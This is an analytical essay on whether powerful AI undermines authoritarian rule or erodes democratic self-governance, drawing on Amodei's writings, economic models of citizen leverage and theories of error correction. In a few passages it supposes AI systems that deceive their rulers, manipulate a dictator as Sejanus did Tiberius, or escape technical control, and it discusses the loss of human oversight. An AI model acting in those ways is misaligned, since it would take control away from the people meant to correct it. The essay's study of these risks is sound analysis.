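# Does powerful AI make authoritarian rule unsustainable, or does it weaken self-governance?

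## The two claims and the assumptions behind them

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared autocracy with feudalism. He wrote that feudalism became unworkable with the industrial revolution, and that the age of powerful AI could lead to the conclusion that democracy is "the only viable form of government if humanity is to have a good future". Other writers expect the same technology to weaken self-government. They argue that a ruler needs the public less when machines do the work, the fighting and the paperwork, and that elected governments may hand so many decisions to AI that voters have little left to decide. The two forecasts concern different things, and both could come true.

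Under authoritarian rule, or autocracy, no free election can remove the rulers and no independent court, press or opposition can restrain them. Self-governance is a people's actual power to make, contest and reverse the decisions that bind them, and it can shrink even while elections continue as before. In an open society, anyone may criticise those in power, and the criticism can force them to change their policies or leave office. Powerful AI is Amodei's term for systems that match or exceed leading human experts in most intellectual work, act on their own for long periods and run as very many copies at once.

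### What Amodei endorsed and what he was exploring

The feudalism comparison comes near the end of a list of defences against AI-enabled dictatorship. Amodei wants democracies to stop selling chips and datacenters to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), arm themselves with AI, ban their own governments from using mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and build an international taboo against the worst uses. He then offers "an even stronger version of this position": AI-enabled totalitarianism could be so dark that people cannot accept autocracy at all once powerful AI exists. This is a claim about what people should tolerate, based on how bad such a regime would be. He does not argue there that dictators would govern incompetently or lose power. Earlier in the essay he expects powerful AI to strengthen a dictator's hold on power, since the dictator would no longer depend on people willing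 to carry out his orders, and he thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may even be the default outcome within China.

In a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel read Amodei's line about autocracy back to him and asked what he had meant. Patel said it seemed to imply that the CCP cannot exist after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the leading country or company should decide which kinds of government the world may have.

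Amodei answered that he had not necessarily been endorsing that view. He endorsed the more modest position that democracies should worry about authoritarian governments, try to limit their power, and have more bargaining power than they do when countries negotiate the rules of a world with powerful AI. He also thought it quite possible that authoritarianism will become a graver matter than it is now, when Western countries do not react to a dictatorship as they would to a genocide. Amodei said he had been exploring more interventionist views, including the idea that free countries must remove authoritarian governments from the start because AI will make them so hard to displace later. This idea might turn out to be right or too extreme, and he granted that a commitment to overthrow every such government would provoke them into destabilising moves now.

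He then brought up feudalism again, this time as a reason for hope, because new technologies have made forms of government obsolete before. Patel asked why that was hopeful, when the same reasoning could mean that democracy stops being competitive. "Right, it could go either way," Amodei said. He still leaned towards hope. Worse dictatorships will frighten more people, who will work harder to stop them, and dictatorship may become "morally obsolete". (He hoped, too, that people living under dictatorships might get private AI that their rulers cannot take away.)

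That answer gives people a motive to resist but no means of doing so. The January essay itself warns that a population without its own powerful AI would find such a regime very difficult to overthrow. Patel added that even if North Korea's AI were much worse than everybody else's, it might still be enough to keep the regime in power.

The hopeful reading is also newer than the rest of Amodei's view. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he saw no strong reason to believe that AI would structurally advance democracy as he expected it to advance health, and he cited propaganda and surveillance as reasons to fear the opposite. He allowed that AI might come to favour democracy everywhere if democracies controlled the most powerful systems, which makes the outcome depend on who leads in AI. The comparison with feudalism suggests a much stronger claim, that the technology itself pushes in one direction.

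Amodei has a stake in the argument. The export controls he calls for would hold back his company's Chinese competitors. The Decoder reported in January that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. In November the company completed a stock-market listing, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese news digest. But Anthropic's position has also harmed it. The US Department of War declared it a supply chain risk after it refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, as Patel recounts in his March 2026 essay *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. Amodei's stake doesn't make the argument wrong, but his own forecasts should not count as independent evidence for it.

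### What would make each claim true

A regime can be unsustainable in the plain sense that its rulers lose power and a different system replaces theirs. It can also govern badly or fall behind other countries while the same people stay in office, as in Patel's North Korean example. A dictatorship is "morally obsolete" if people find it intolerable, though it may still be stable and even efficient.

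Each of these meanings needs different evidence. Records of how regimes end can show collapse; growth figures, accidents and lost wars can show poor performance; and opinion surveys or the actions of other governments can show moral rejection. Amodei told Patel that feudalism stopped being sustainable and stopped making sense, which is a claim about collapse and performance for historians to check. His conclusion about dictatorships is mostly moral, so the comparison with feudalism gives it little direct support even if the history is right.

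AI could weaken self-governance in two ways. First, someone might use it to overthrow democratic institutions. Amodei fears that AI tools will need so few people to operate them that a democratic government could get round the safeguards that normally keep its military and intelligence services from turning on the population. Second, the institutions might survive while the real decisions pass to AI. Parliament would still sit and elections would still take place, but ministers would sign what an AI system had drafted because no official could do the analysis as well or as fast. This is part of a wider process called gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people in many small steps and they lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without anyone seizing power. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post by someone who works on AI safety, argues that if AI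 systems are more intelligent than people, the temptation to give them more control for economic or military advantage may be hard to resist, but that legislators and the public can choose otherwise.

This kind of drift became the subject of a public quarrel in November 2026. Axios had reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity eventually to hand decision-making authority to superintelligent systems, and think that in certain circumstances it should (summarised in Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance*). Amodei rejected the idea the same day, writing in a post that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security" (quoted in Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026). According to Infobae's *Ceder la gobernanza a la IA es una mala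 idea* (2026), he added that defenders of autocracy since the Greeks and Romans have promised faster and better decisions, and his argument against them applies word for word to government by AI.

The parallel between AI rule and autocracy connects the two claims. A government run by an AI whose decisions no election can reverse and no court can overrule would differ from other autocracies only in who rules. But this is an argument about legitimacy, so it gives no reason to expect that people will refuse such a government or that it will fail.

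Business Today's *Should humans hand over decisions to AI?* reports that Amodei does not object to AI taking over particular tasks, such as driving cars or designing cancer drugs, but distinguishes this from handing over control of society. This distinction is harder to maintain in government, because much of governing consists of tasks such as assessing benefit claims, estimating the cost of bills and choosing whom to inspect. A state could automate these one by one without ever deciding to give up control. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that the democratic process is already missing, since nobody voted for companies to build AGI.

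Autocracy and self-governance can move independently, which gives four combinations.

| | Self-governance holds up or grows stronger | Self-governance grows weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracy grows weaker | Only the claim about autocracy is true. Dictatorships fail, and citizens of democracies keep real control or gain more of it. | Both claims are true. Dictatorships fail, while elected governments pass their decisions to AI that voters do not control. |
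| Autocracy holds up or grows stronger | Both claims are false. Dictators entrench themselves with AI, and democracies elsewhere stay healthy. | Only the claim about self-governance is true. Dictators entrench themselves, and citizens of democracies lose control as well. |

Amodei's hope for a democracy "improved and reinvigorated by AI" belongs in the top left. His worry, in the interview, about a world split in two, with one part totalitarian and very hard to displace, fits the bottom left as long as the other part remains free. People most easily overlook the top right. It can easily come about if democratic institutions survive but decisions gradually pass to AI. It is harder to reach through a coup, because a faction that overthrows a democracy creates a new autocracy, which would also have to prove unsustainable.

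### The assumptions

Amodei gets to his conclusion about autocracy through moral revulsion. Another argument starts from error correction, the process in which someone notices a mistake and reports it, and the people who can act believe the report and put the mistake right. It depends on these assumptions:

- Powerful AI needs continual correction by outsiders, meaning people who neither built the system nor ordered its use. If developers can remove the faults before release, or if AI can reliably check itself, a regime loses little by silencing its critics.
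- Closed regimes cannot obtain that correction. The more a ruler punishes unwelcome speech, the less he learns about what citizens think and officials do, which is the information problem of autocracy. He might still tolerate technical criticism while he bans the political kind, or import systems that open societies have already corrected.
- The resulting failures cost the rulers power. A government that can make the public bear the damage may govern badly for decades.

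AI can bring a regime down by this route only if all of these assumptions hold. If the failures happen but don't cause the rulers to lose power, the regime performs poorly but survives. A person can reject authoritarian rule on moral grounds without accepting any of these assumptions.

The claim about self-governance has its own assumptions:

- AI can replace workers, soldiers and officials. Rulers need these people's work, taxes, military service or obedience, and that need gives the population a hold over them, known as citizen leverage. In East Germany one percent of the population served as informants on top of the full-time Stasi staff, as Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) recalls.
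- Rulers keep control of the AI. A system that deceives the ruler, or that answers to the company that trained it, threatens him too.
- People cannot or do not check it. Human oversight is the ability of people to understand, check, stop and reverse what an AI system decides or does. It can fail because the systems are too complex or too fast, or simply because people stop looking.

A ruler can use AI to free himself from the public only if all of this is true. The quieter drift of decisions to AI can happen whether or not rulers stay in control, as long as AI does the officials' work and nobody effectively checks the results.

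The two sets of assumptions are in tension. If AI becomes too complex for outsiders to check, human oversight fails, and so does the case against autocracy that rests on open societies being better at correcting errors. On this argument, both claims can hold at once only if some outsiders, such as independent researchers or rival companies, can still find the faults while the general public has no say over the systems. If rulers lost control of AI, however, that would weaken a dictator without returning any power to his subjects.

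### Powerful AI and the systems of late 2026

Amodei's full definition of powerful AI is a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, has every tool that a person working remotely has, and carries out tasks of hours, days or weeks by itself. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner can run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, working separately or together, which Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In June 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely to arrive if AI's past pattern of improving with computing power continues for "only a year or two longer". The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is more worried than Amodei about the dangers but more doubtful about the dates. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he gave powerful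 AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

The three big US laboratories all released new flagship models in November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, three of Google's Gemini 4 models between the 10th and the 18th, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. Their abilities are high but uneven. By Anthropic's own figures, Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, and 51.4% on AutomationBench. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and that OpenAI gives access only to approved security customers. Progress seems to have sped up. Punto Informatico's *Dario Amodei* reports a November assessment by METR, a non-profit that studies AI safety, which found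 Anthropic's models improving at about twice the historical rate, mainly because AI now helps with the research. Anthropic still does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build its own successors without meaningful human supervision.

Evidence from these systems may mislead us about powerful AI in either direction. In March Patel judged that language models were probably not yet in use for mission-critical work. Studies of how governments use AI today therefore mostly cover tools that assist officials and soldiers, while the claim about self-governance concerns tools that replace them. More assistance does not lead smoothly to replacement, as Amodei's account of farm machinery illustrates. While machines did part of the job, farmers became more productive and their wages rose, and this can continue even when machines do 90% of the work. Farm employment fell steeply only once machines did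 almost everything. If citizens' leverage follows the same path, partial automation could increase it until shortly before they lose it, and statistics from the years in between would suggest the wrong conclusion.

Falling prices create a similar problem. Patel estimated that the United States has 100 million surveillance cameras and that a cheap open model could read one frame from each every ten seconds for about $30 billion a year. If the price of a given level of ability falls tenfold annually, as he assumes, the same surveillance would cost $300 million two years later. A government that does not watch everyone now may want to but lack the money.

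Reliability is no easier to extrapolate. Amodei warns that problems can arise in training and not appear in testing or small-scale use, because models behave differently under different circumstances, so a clean record in limited use is weak evidence of what will happen when a whole administration depends on the system. Developers may also fix the faults that outsiders keep finding in present models, so today's need for correction may not be permanent. Present systems are a better guide to how people behave around them, including whether officials overrule a machine when they have the chance and whether bad news about a system reaches someone able to act on it. Those habits will probably change more slowly than the models.

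## The theory that managing AI requires an open society

According to the argument from error correction, autocracies will run powerful AI badly. Complex systems fail in ways their designers did not foresee, and the people who notice are often outsiders or subordinates. To fix these failures, those people must be free to say what they have seen, and somebody must be able to force a change on those in charge. Autocracies punish people for speaking and leave nobody able to force the change.

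Most of the reasoning is older than modern AI. Karl Popper wrote about criticism and the ability to remove rulers, Friedrich Hayek about knowledge scattered among millions of people, and Ronald Wintrobe and Timur Kuran about what people hide from a dictator out of fear. Of the four, only Popper was mainly defending voting.

### From a hidden fault to a forced repair

Machine learning systems can fail on inputs that people would find easy. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) gives the example of black and white stickers that stop a self-driving car from recognising a stop sign. It also describes a recruitment tool that Amazon trained on CVs its own recruiters had evaluated, and that then discriminated against women. Testing how well the tool matched the recruiters' past decisions would not have exposed this fault, because the tool had copied their bias. Somebody had to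 ask whether the tool treated women fairly, and the applicants had the most reason to ask.

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gave a general reason why the centre misses such things. Decisions depend in large part on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a central authority, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality. Planners must therefore leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

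Hayek was arguing for the price system over central economic planning. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economise without knowing why. A dictatorship that allows markets gets much of this benefit without holding elections. Hayek also conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge. By that reasoning, if the faults of AI are scientific matters, experts in a good laboratory are better placed than a parliament to understand them, but local people are better placed to understand a fault in how a benefits system treats seasonal workers in one fishing town.

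Popper (1988), in *The open society and its enemies revisited*, argued that philosophers since Plato had wasted their effort on the question of who should rule. He asked instead how to constitute the state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without violence. He thought that dismissing a government by majority vote was the best procedure anyone had invented so far, though he did not claim that majorities are usually right. Voters who could not have designed a policy can still judge it after living with its results. The same applies to AI, because a pensioner can know that a model has stopped her pension without understanding the model.

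But an election can remove a government without fixing the defect. Elections happen only every few years, and engineers can't learn from the results what to repair. The theory therefore has to rely on much more than voting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes Popper's open society as one whose people and institutions have the same critical spirit as natural science. Those institutions include newspapers, courts and universities, which work between elections.

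### How fear filters bad news

In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe described the information problem of autocracy as the dictator's dilemma. A ruler who can punish everyone cannot tell whether the people who praise him support him or fear him.

Timur Kuran, also an economist, studied the same problem from the subjects' side. He used the term "preference falsification" for publicly stating a view one does not privately hold. His article on the revolutions of 1989, *Now Out of Never* (1991), shows how this can hide a revolution until it starts. In a group of ten people, for example, each person might protest only once a certain share of the group is already protesting. If their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%, the person with a threshold of zero protests, which makes 10%, and nobody follows. If one of the 20% thresholds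 drops to 10%, that person joins and brings the total to 20%, which is enough for the next person to join, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. The secret police would have counted one dissident the day before in both cases, so they could not have told from that count which group was about to revolt.

The theoretical paper *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models how repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. Repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but raises what he stands to lose if he falls. He therefore puts more weight on loyalty than on competence when choosing subordinates (the loyalty–competence trade-off), which makes wrong policies more likely. The model shows how a rational dictator could end up in an informational bubble, but it does not measure how often this happens.

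Simple arithmetic shows how quickly a hierarchy loses information. Suppose that bad news must pass through five levels of officials, and that each level suppresses it 20% of the time. The share that reaches the top is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

In a hypothetical chain of five officials who each pass on four reports in five, about a third of the reports reach the ruler. This assumes that every report is equally likely to be suppressed, but real officials probably suppress the most embarrassing news most often. A ruler who knew the rate could estimate the true number of accidents by tripling the number in the monthly report. But knowing the rate would not help him recover a suppressed warning about a particular design flaw, like the one in the reactors at Chernobyl.

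Democracies have hierarchies too, and a ministry in Paris with five levels of timid officials would lose just as much. Their advantage is that they have other ways to expose a fault. If a newspaper, a court and an opposition politician each have an independent 33% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%, but that gain disappears if all three are afraid of the same person.

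### When AI skips the levels

A ruler with capable AI can have it read every hospital record, complaint and inspection report in the country, rather than wait for officials to summarise them. In the example, this removes all five levels.

AI does not remove the people at the bottom, who decide what to report. If they report 80% of the faults they see, about 26% of those faults would reach the top through the old chain of officials, compared with 80% through AI. Officials relied on the same people and lost two-thirds of what they heard, so the common objection that AI only learns from people who already censor themselves is incomplete. The ruler would be worse informed only if people reported much less once they knew that AI was collecting their reports. In this example, the share they report would have to fall from 80% to below 26%.

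Before the COVID-19 pandemic, China already had a channel of this kind, an internet-based disease reporting system that the government built after the 2003 SARS outbreak. According to Farrell and colleagues, the authorities in Wuhan did not use it. They punished Li Wenliang, the doctor who first reported a SARS-like infection, and kept announcing "no new cases" until important local political meetings were over. Local officials did not need to alter reports in transit because they could stop people from sending them.

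A serious reply to the theory is that a more capable system might have caught the outbreak anyway, from pharmacy sales or the number of cars outside hospitals. Much useful data does not depend on people daring to report the truth. Satellite images can show that a factory is idle whatever its manager says. But such data is less useful for explaining why the factory is idle, and it reveals even less about how people would behave if they thought the regime was weak, which is what a ruler in Kuran's example would most want to know.

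Farrell, Newman and Wallace think AI could make the ruler's ignorance worse. A machine learning system adjusts itself according to feedback, so the result depends on who defines success and what data the system receives. In a dictatorship, the leader's ideology shapes both. For example, a system that learns to identify dissidents from arrest records sends the police to the groups they already suspect. The police make more arrests there, and the new arrests appear to confirm the suspicion. This also happens in democracies, but there the people targeted can see it and protest with some chance of success. In an autocracy, the algorithms have the same bias as the officials, and nobody inside the regime can see it. They call the outcome an "AI-fueled spiral of delusion" and expect it to end in unrest and instability.

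The mechanism is plausible, but most of the article's evidence involves tools older than AI. Chinese local officials manipulated growth statistics because their promotion depended on them. In the campaign against rural poverty, some moved villagers into city apartments to meet their targets, and the villagers became poor again. These cases show that people cheat on numerical targets even without AI. The poverty case is also evidence against the theory, because Xi Jinping later acknowledged flaws in the campaign, which means that news of them had reached him.

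The cases also do not show that delusion brings a regime down. The article cites the famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed about 30 million people while provincial officials withheld accurate figures. The Communist Party stayed in power. It also survived the zero-COVID policy, which the article criticised in the autumn of 2022 and the government dropped that December after street protests. The public suffered most of the harm in both cases. The record supports the claim that closed regimes correct themselves late and after terrible harm, but gives little support to the claim that they cannot last.

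### The ruler's dependence on his adviser

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has long warned that AI could favour tyranny by concentrating data. In *Nexus* (2024) he adds that it endangers the tyrant. An AI trying to take control of the United States could learn to manipulate the president but would still have to deal with Congress, the courts, state governors, the press and large companies. In a dictatorship it would need to manipulate only one person. Harari compares this with the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and came to depend on Sejanus, the commander of his guard, for information about Rome.

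This argument is about seizing power, so it applies whether or not the AI makes mistakes, but it does require the checks to be independent of each other. If the president, the senators, the judges and the journalists all consult the same model, a democracy has fewer checks than its constitution sets out. A careful dictator could run several systems from different suppliers and set them against each other, as dictators have done with their secret services.

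Harari also thinks that chatbots will struggle with official doublespeak. The Russian constitution guarantees freedom of speech and forbids censorship. Russians know not to take this literally, but a chatbot told to uphold Russian law and values might, and start criticising the government for violating them. To prevent this, the regime's engineers would have to state explicitly a rule that the regime denies having.

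That difficulty looks temporary. Language models learn unwritten conventions from examples, and a censored press supplies plenty of them. A harder problem is that a model that repeats the official story to the public also gives the government poor advice. The regime would want a second, uncensored version for its own use. It would then have to decide which officials could use that version, so the information problem would return as a dispute over access.

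Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. He says these states govern through threats and through appeals to loyalty and sacrifice, neither of which works on an autonomous AI agent. No court can jail it, and any loyalty it shows is only simulated. He therefore rejects the idea that AI could free a dictator from the loyalty–competence trade-off by being brilliant and having no ambitions of its own.

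Veitch thinks democratic laws and elections are equally unable to hold autonomous AI to account, and he calls the belief that they can the "democracy fallacy". His argument assumes that the systems have already escaped ordinary technical control. Until they do, an operator who distrusts an AI agent can restrict its access, retrain it or delete it, and does not need to frighten it.

### Whether the centre can now know enough

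Hayek's part of the argument may not hold with powerful AI. The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that he was right about the limits of his time, but that AI removes two of them by turning knowledge that people could not write down into data a headquarters can collect, and by letting the headquarters process far more of that data.

Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, for example a café chain and the people who run two of its cafés. Everyone puts in effort first and bargains over the proceeds afterwards, so people work harder if ownership strengthens their bargaining position. As long as only the managers know their neighbourhood, they should own the cafés, because ownership gives them more reason to find out what customers like and is of no use to a headquarters that lacks this knowledge.

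Once AI can transfer the local knowledge, headquarters can take over both the knowledge and the ovens. Let λ (lambda) be the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort. Let α (alpha) be the fraction of that value, before the multiplication, that the manager could realise without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to produce more if

λ > 1 + 3α.

With α at one half, coordination has to make the manager's effort more than 2.5 times as valuable. The condition changes if there are N cafés and headquarters can process only K of them:

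λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α again at one half, central control is worthwhile when λ is above about 15 if headquarters can handle ten of the cafés. If it can handle all 100, the threshold falls to about 1.5. Central control may be worthwhile even below these thresholds, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

The early evidence comes from retailing. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to its head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people keep an advantage in physical skill, in reading faces and in rare cases with little data, and that local decisions can be faster when the central office is far away. They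 expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy.

This is a strong answer to Hayek but a much weaker one to Wintrobe and Kuran, because nobody in the model lies. A till records the sale of peppermint ice cream whether or not the shop assistant is afraid of head office, but a district official whose harvest has failed has good reason to falsify the record. A central system that relies on that record will make mistakes with high confidence. Both retailers were also closed organisations inside an open society, with competitors and with customers who could shop elsewhere, so their success is poor evidence about a state that faces neither.

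In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Goldfarb replies that AI could just as well move knowledge away from the centre. A franchise's headquarters holds much of its knowledge about marketing and supply chains, and AI could give that knowledge to a single restaurant owner. He also doubts that a model of firms supports conclusions about command economies. If he is right about the spread of AI, outsiders will become better at finding faults in what governments do. He warns that the same spread could increase polarisation and make misinformation campaigns and cyberattacks easier.

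Over time, a central planner could run short of knowledge to draw on. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises a model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar in which people add to society's general knowledge while they study their own problems. AI agents give them less reason to study, and in the extreme case useful shared knowledge gradually disappears. This would hurt an open society at least as much as a central planner, since citizens who have stopped learning how things work are less likely to notice when something goes wrong.

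### Democracy, or only expert criticism?

Even a dictator who never faces an election wants the fault repaired if the AI that runs his electricity grid misreads a sensor. His engineers know more about the fault than voters would, and he can promise not to punish them for reporting it. Closed organisations can handle such faults well. Chinese airlines went from August 2010 to March 2022 without a fatal crash, although Chinese voters could not dismiss the government that regulates them. These airlines fly mostly Boeing and Airbus aircraft, whose faults foreign regulators also investigate, so China relied partly on other countries to find and correct faults, and it could do the same with AI.

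The promise is harder to keep when the fault lies in something the ruler wants. An engineer who reports that the police system repeatedly flags harmless members of a minority is criticising the policy as well as the software. The ruler may have ordered the policy himself, and he can withdraw the engineer's protection at any time. The engineers never learn of other faults, because only the people harmed by them can see them, and those people are not approved critics.

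Some Chinese intellectuals have tried to adopt Popper's method without his politics. According to *Popper's Return Engagement* in The National Interest, three scholars at a 1987 conference in Wuhan called China's leaders true followers of Popper because the leaders had replaced utopian plans with his "piecemeal social engineering", or reform by small steps. The scholars did not mention his writing about closed societies. Small steps help a government learn only if people are allowed to report that a step has failed, and a dictator will allow this only as long as he finds the reports useful.

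Expert criticism is enough to correct faults that embarrass nobody powerful. Correcting the others requires someone who can overrule the people in charge, and a regime that regularly allowed this would give up part of what makes it an autocracy. The theory is therefore more convincing about the abuse of AI than about its technical safety, although its supporters often have technical safety in mind.

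Open societies may not meet the theory's requirements either. Farrell and colleagues point out that voters punish governments for things beyond their control, and that opposition parties have reasons to exaggerate. Contractors for American telecoms companies flooded a public consultation on internet regulation with bogus comments under stolen email addresses, and language models make it far easier to do this convincingly. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite evidence that US policy follows the wishes of economic elites and organised interests more closely than those of average citizens. Veitch adds that trade secrecy shields the companies that sell surveillance systems to governments, and that the governments have little wish to publish how well the systems work. People in such a country may speak freely about an AI system but be unable to find out what it does or get anyone to change it.

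Popper could have accepted most of this. He chose democracy because he thought dictatorship was certainly evil, and he allowed that the goodness of democracy "may be doubtful". But people can learn from a mistake only if they survive it and can still change course, and this limits his method of learning from mistakes more for powerful AI than for pensions or taxes. If an AI system could do irreversible damage, the freedom to complain afterwards would help very little. Outsiders would have to find the fault before anyone used the system, and even in a democracy they can do that only if the developer gives them access or the law requires it to.

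## The theory that rulers will stop needing the people

Faults in a government's AI endanger the ruler only if somebody can hold him accountable for them. Without free elections, the threat has to come from the leverage citizens have because they can refuse to mine, pay taxes or fight. If machines do the mining and the fighting, a dictator could govern badly and stay in power. People in democracies might also lose the leverage their ancestors used to win the vote.

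### Why an elite would share power

The best-known model of how ordinary people turned this leverage into political rights comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In their model, a small, rich elite governs a poor majority that wants some of the wealth. The majority is usually too disorganised to get it, but sometimes, such as during a slump, it can threaten a general strike or a revolution. The elite must then choose between repression, handouts and extending the vote.

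Handouts may not calm anyone, because the elite can take them back once the crowds have gone home, and the crowds know it. The vote is harder to take back, and it gives the majority a say over taxes in quiet years too. The elite gives up power because nobody would believe a mere promise. Earl Grey, the prime minister who brought in Britain's electoral reform, is believed to have said that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution", according to von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*

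Some invented numbers show how the choice depends on labour. Suppose that a country produces 100, and that extending the vote would cost the elite 20 in higher taxes. If the elite refuses, the workers strike. The strike succeeds half the time, and when it does the elite loses everything that labour produces. The elite concedes if

chance of success × output of labour > cost of conceding.

If labour produces 60 of the 100, refusing costs the elite 0.5 × 60 = 30 on average. That is more than the 20 it would lose by extending the vote, so it extends the vote. If machines do most of the work and labour produces only 10, refusing costs 5, so the elite refuses and keeps its money. The two choices cost the same when labour produces 40. In the first case, a promise of 20 would not have prevented the strike if the workers expected the elite to keep the promise for only a fifth of the time, because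 the promise would then be worth 4 to them.

AI could also change the chance that a strike succeeds. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that AI is a tool of repression but also helps activists organise and makes corruption harder to hide. But when labour produces only 10, the elite loses only 10 even if a strike is certain to succeed, so it still refuses to concede. The protesters would have to threaten something other than the loss of their work.

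### What growth changes

Now suppose that AI raises the country's output from 100 to 1,000 while labour still produces 10. A concession of 20 buys people the same goods as before, but it takes 2% of output instead of 20%. An elite that counts only money and fears only a strike would still refuse, since conceding costs 20 and refusing costs 5. But a richer elite has more to lose from disorder. If unrest also brings a 3% chance of losing everything, the cost of refusing rises by 3 to 8 when output is 100, and the elite refuses. When output is 1,000, the cost rises by 30 to about 35, and the elite concedes. An elite with 1,000 might also give up 20 out of mild sympathy.

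This happier result is fragile. If people want a fifth of output rather than a fixed standard of living, conceding costs the elite 200, so it refuses. It also refuses if AI-assisted policing cuts the chance of losing everything from 3% to 1%, because refusing then costs only about 15.

An elite may also be more willing to give up money than power. If it can pay for everyone's comfort with a small part of its wealth, it may do so and keep control of the government. In the original model, people hold out for the vote because they distrust the elite's promises. People whose work no longer matters may distrust those promises just as much, but they have less power to insist on anything better. They could live well without governing themselves, but only for as long as the ruler chooses.

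Citizens of today's democracies start from a stronger position, because they already have the vote and can use it to tax the owners of AI while their labour still counts. Retired people show that voters can do well without working. Poverty among older Americans fell from 30% in 1967 to 13% in 2000, entirely because of higher Social Security benefits, according to research cited in Carvalho's *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). Carvalho thinks the American welfare state is unaffordable in its present form, but also that no government can dismantle it. The second claim is hard to reconcile with his view that elites will provide for people only as long as they need their labour. But the vote protects pensioners only as long as officials, judges and soldiers carry out what voters decide.

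States have existed for about 5,000 years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until recently. Democracy has been common for only about two centuries. If it spread because rulers came to need factory workers and mass armies, it may last only from industrialisation until full automation. Based on these dates alone, a large decline in democracy is more likely than not, but the dates are weak evidence. Some trends that had lasted two centuries, like European witch-hunting, died out, while others, like the spread of Christianity and Islam, continued for more than a thousand years.

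### Armies, schools and oil

Strikes are only one possible reason why elites shared power. Von Knebel reviewed political scientists' and economists' explanations for why democracy arose and why it survives, and asked how large-scale automation would affect each one. The first three rows of the table cover democracy's rise, and the last three cover its survival.

| What helped democracy | What von Knebel expects from automation |
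|---|---|
| Economic growth that also reduced inequality | Growth continues, but inequality probably rises, so the rich have more to fear from voters |
| Rulers' need for mass armies | Falls as autonomous weapons replace soldiers |
| Employers' need for educated workers | Falls, although AI talent is scarce for now |
| Possibly faster innovation in democracies | No clear reason for a lead once AI does most of the inventing |
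| Success in war | Soldiers' motivation matters less, and autocracies may use controversial weapons more freely |
| Better use of information | The advantage most likely to disappear |

He considers the automation of labour and rising inequality the greatest threats, with military automation and cheaper repression adding to them. His argument covers several reasons rulers have needed the people, so someone who doubts that strikes won the vote still has to explain what would replace the army and the schools.

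Von Knebel's review concentrates on transitions that leaders began or helped along and sets revolutions aside, so its conclusion that democracy grew out of the needs of elites follows partly from the choice of cases. He doubts that fear of an armed population was the main cause, because there is little correlation between gun ownership and democracy. Libyans had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 but still needed NATO's aircraft to remove Muammar al-Qaddafi. He also notes a gap in the explanation based on education. Public schools take decades to produce benefits, and those benefits are spread so widely that no single factory owner had much reason to support the schools.

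In 2025, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named the economic part of the theory the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the idea that governments with oil neglect their people because they don't depend on them for revenue. A state that lives on income tax benefits from healthy, educated citizens, but it could do without them if it lived on the earnings of AI. Drago and Laine's version doesn't require the confrontation that workers lose in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, because the government just has less reason to build schools.

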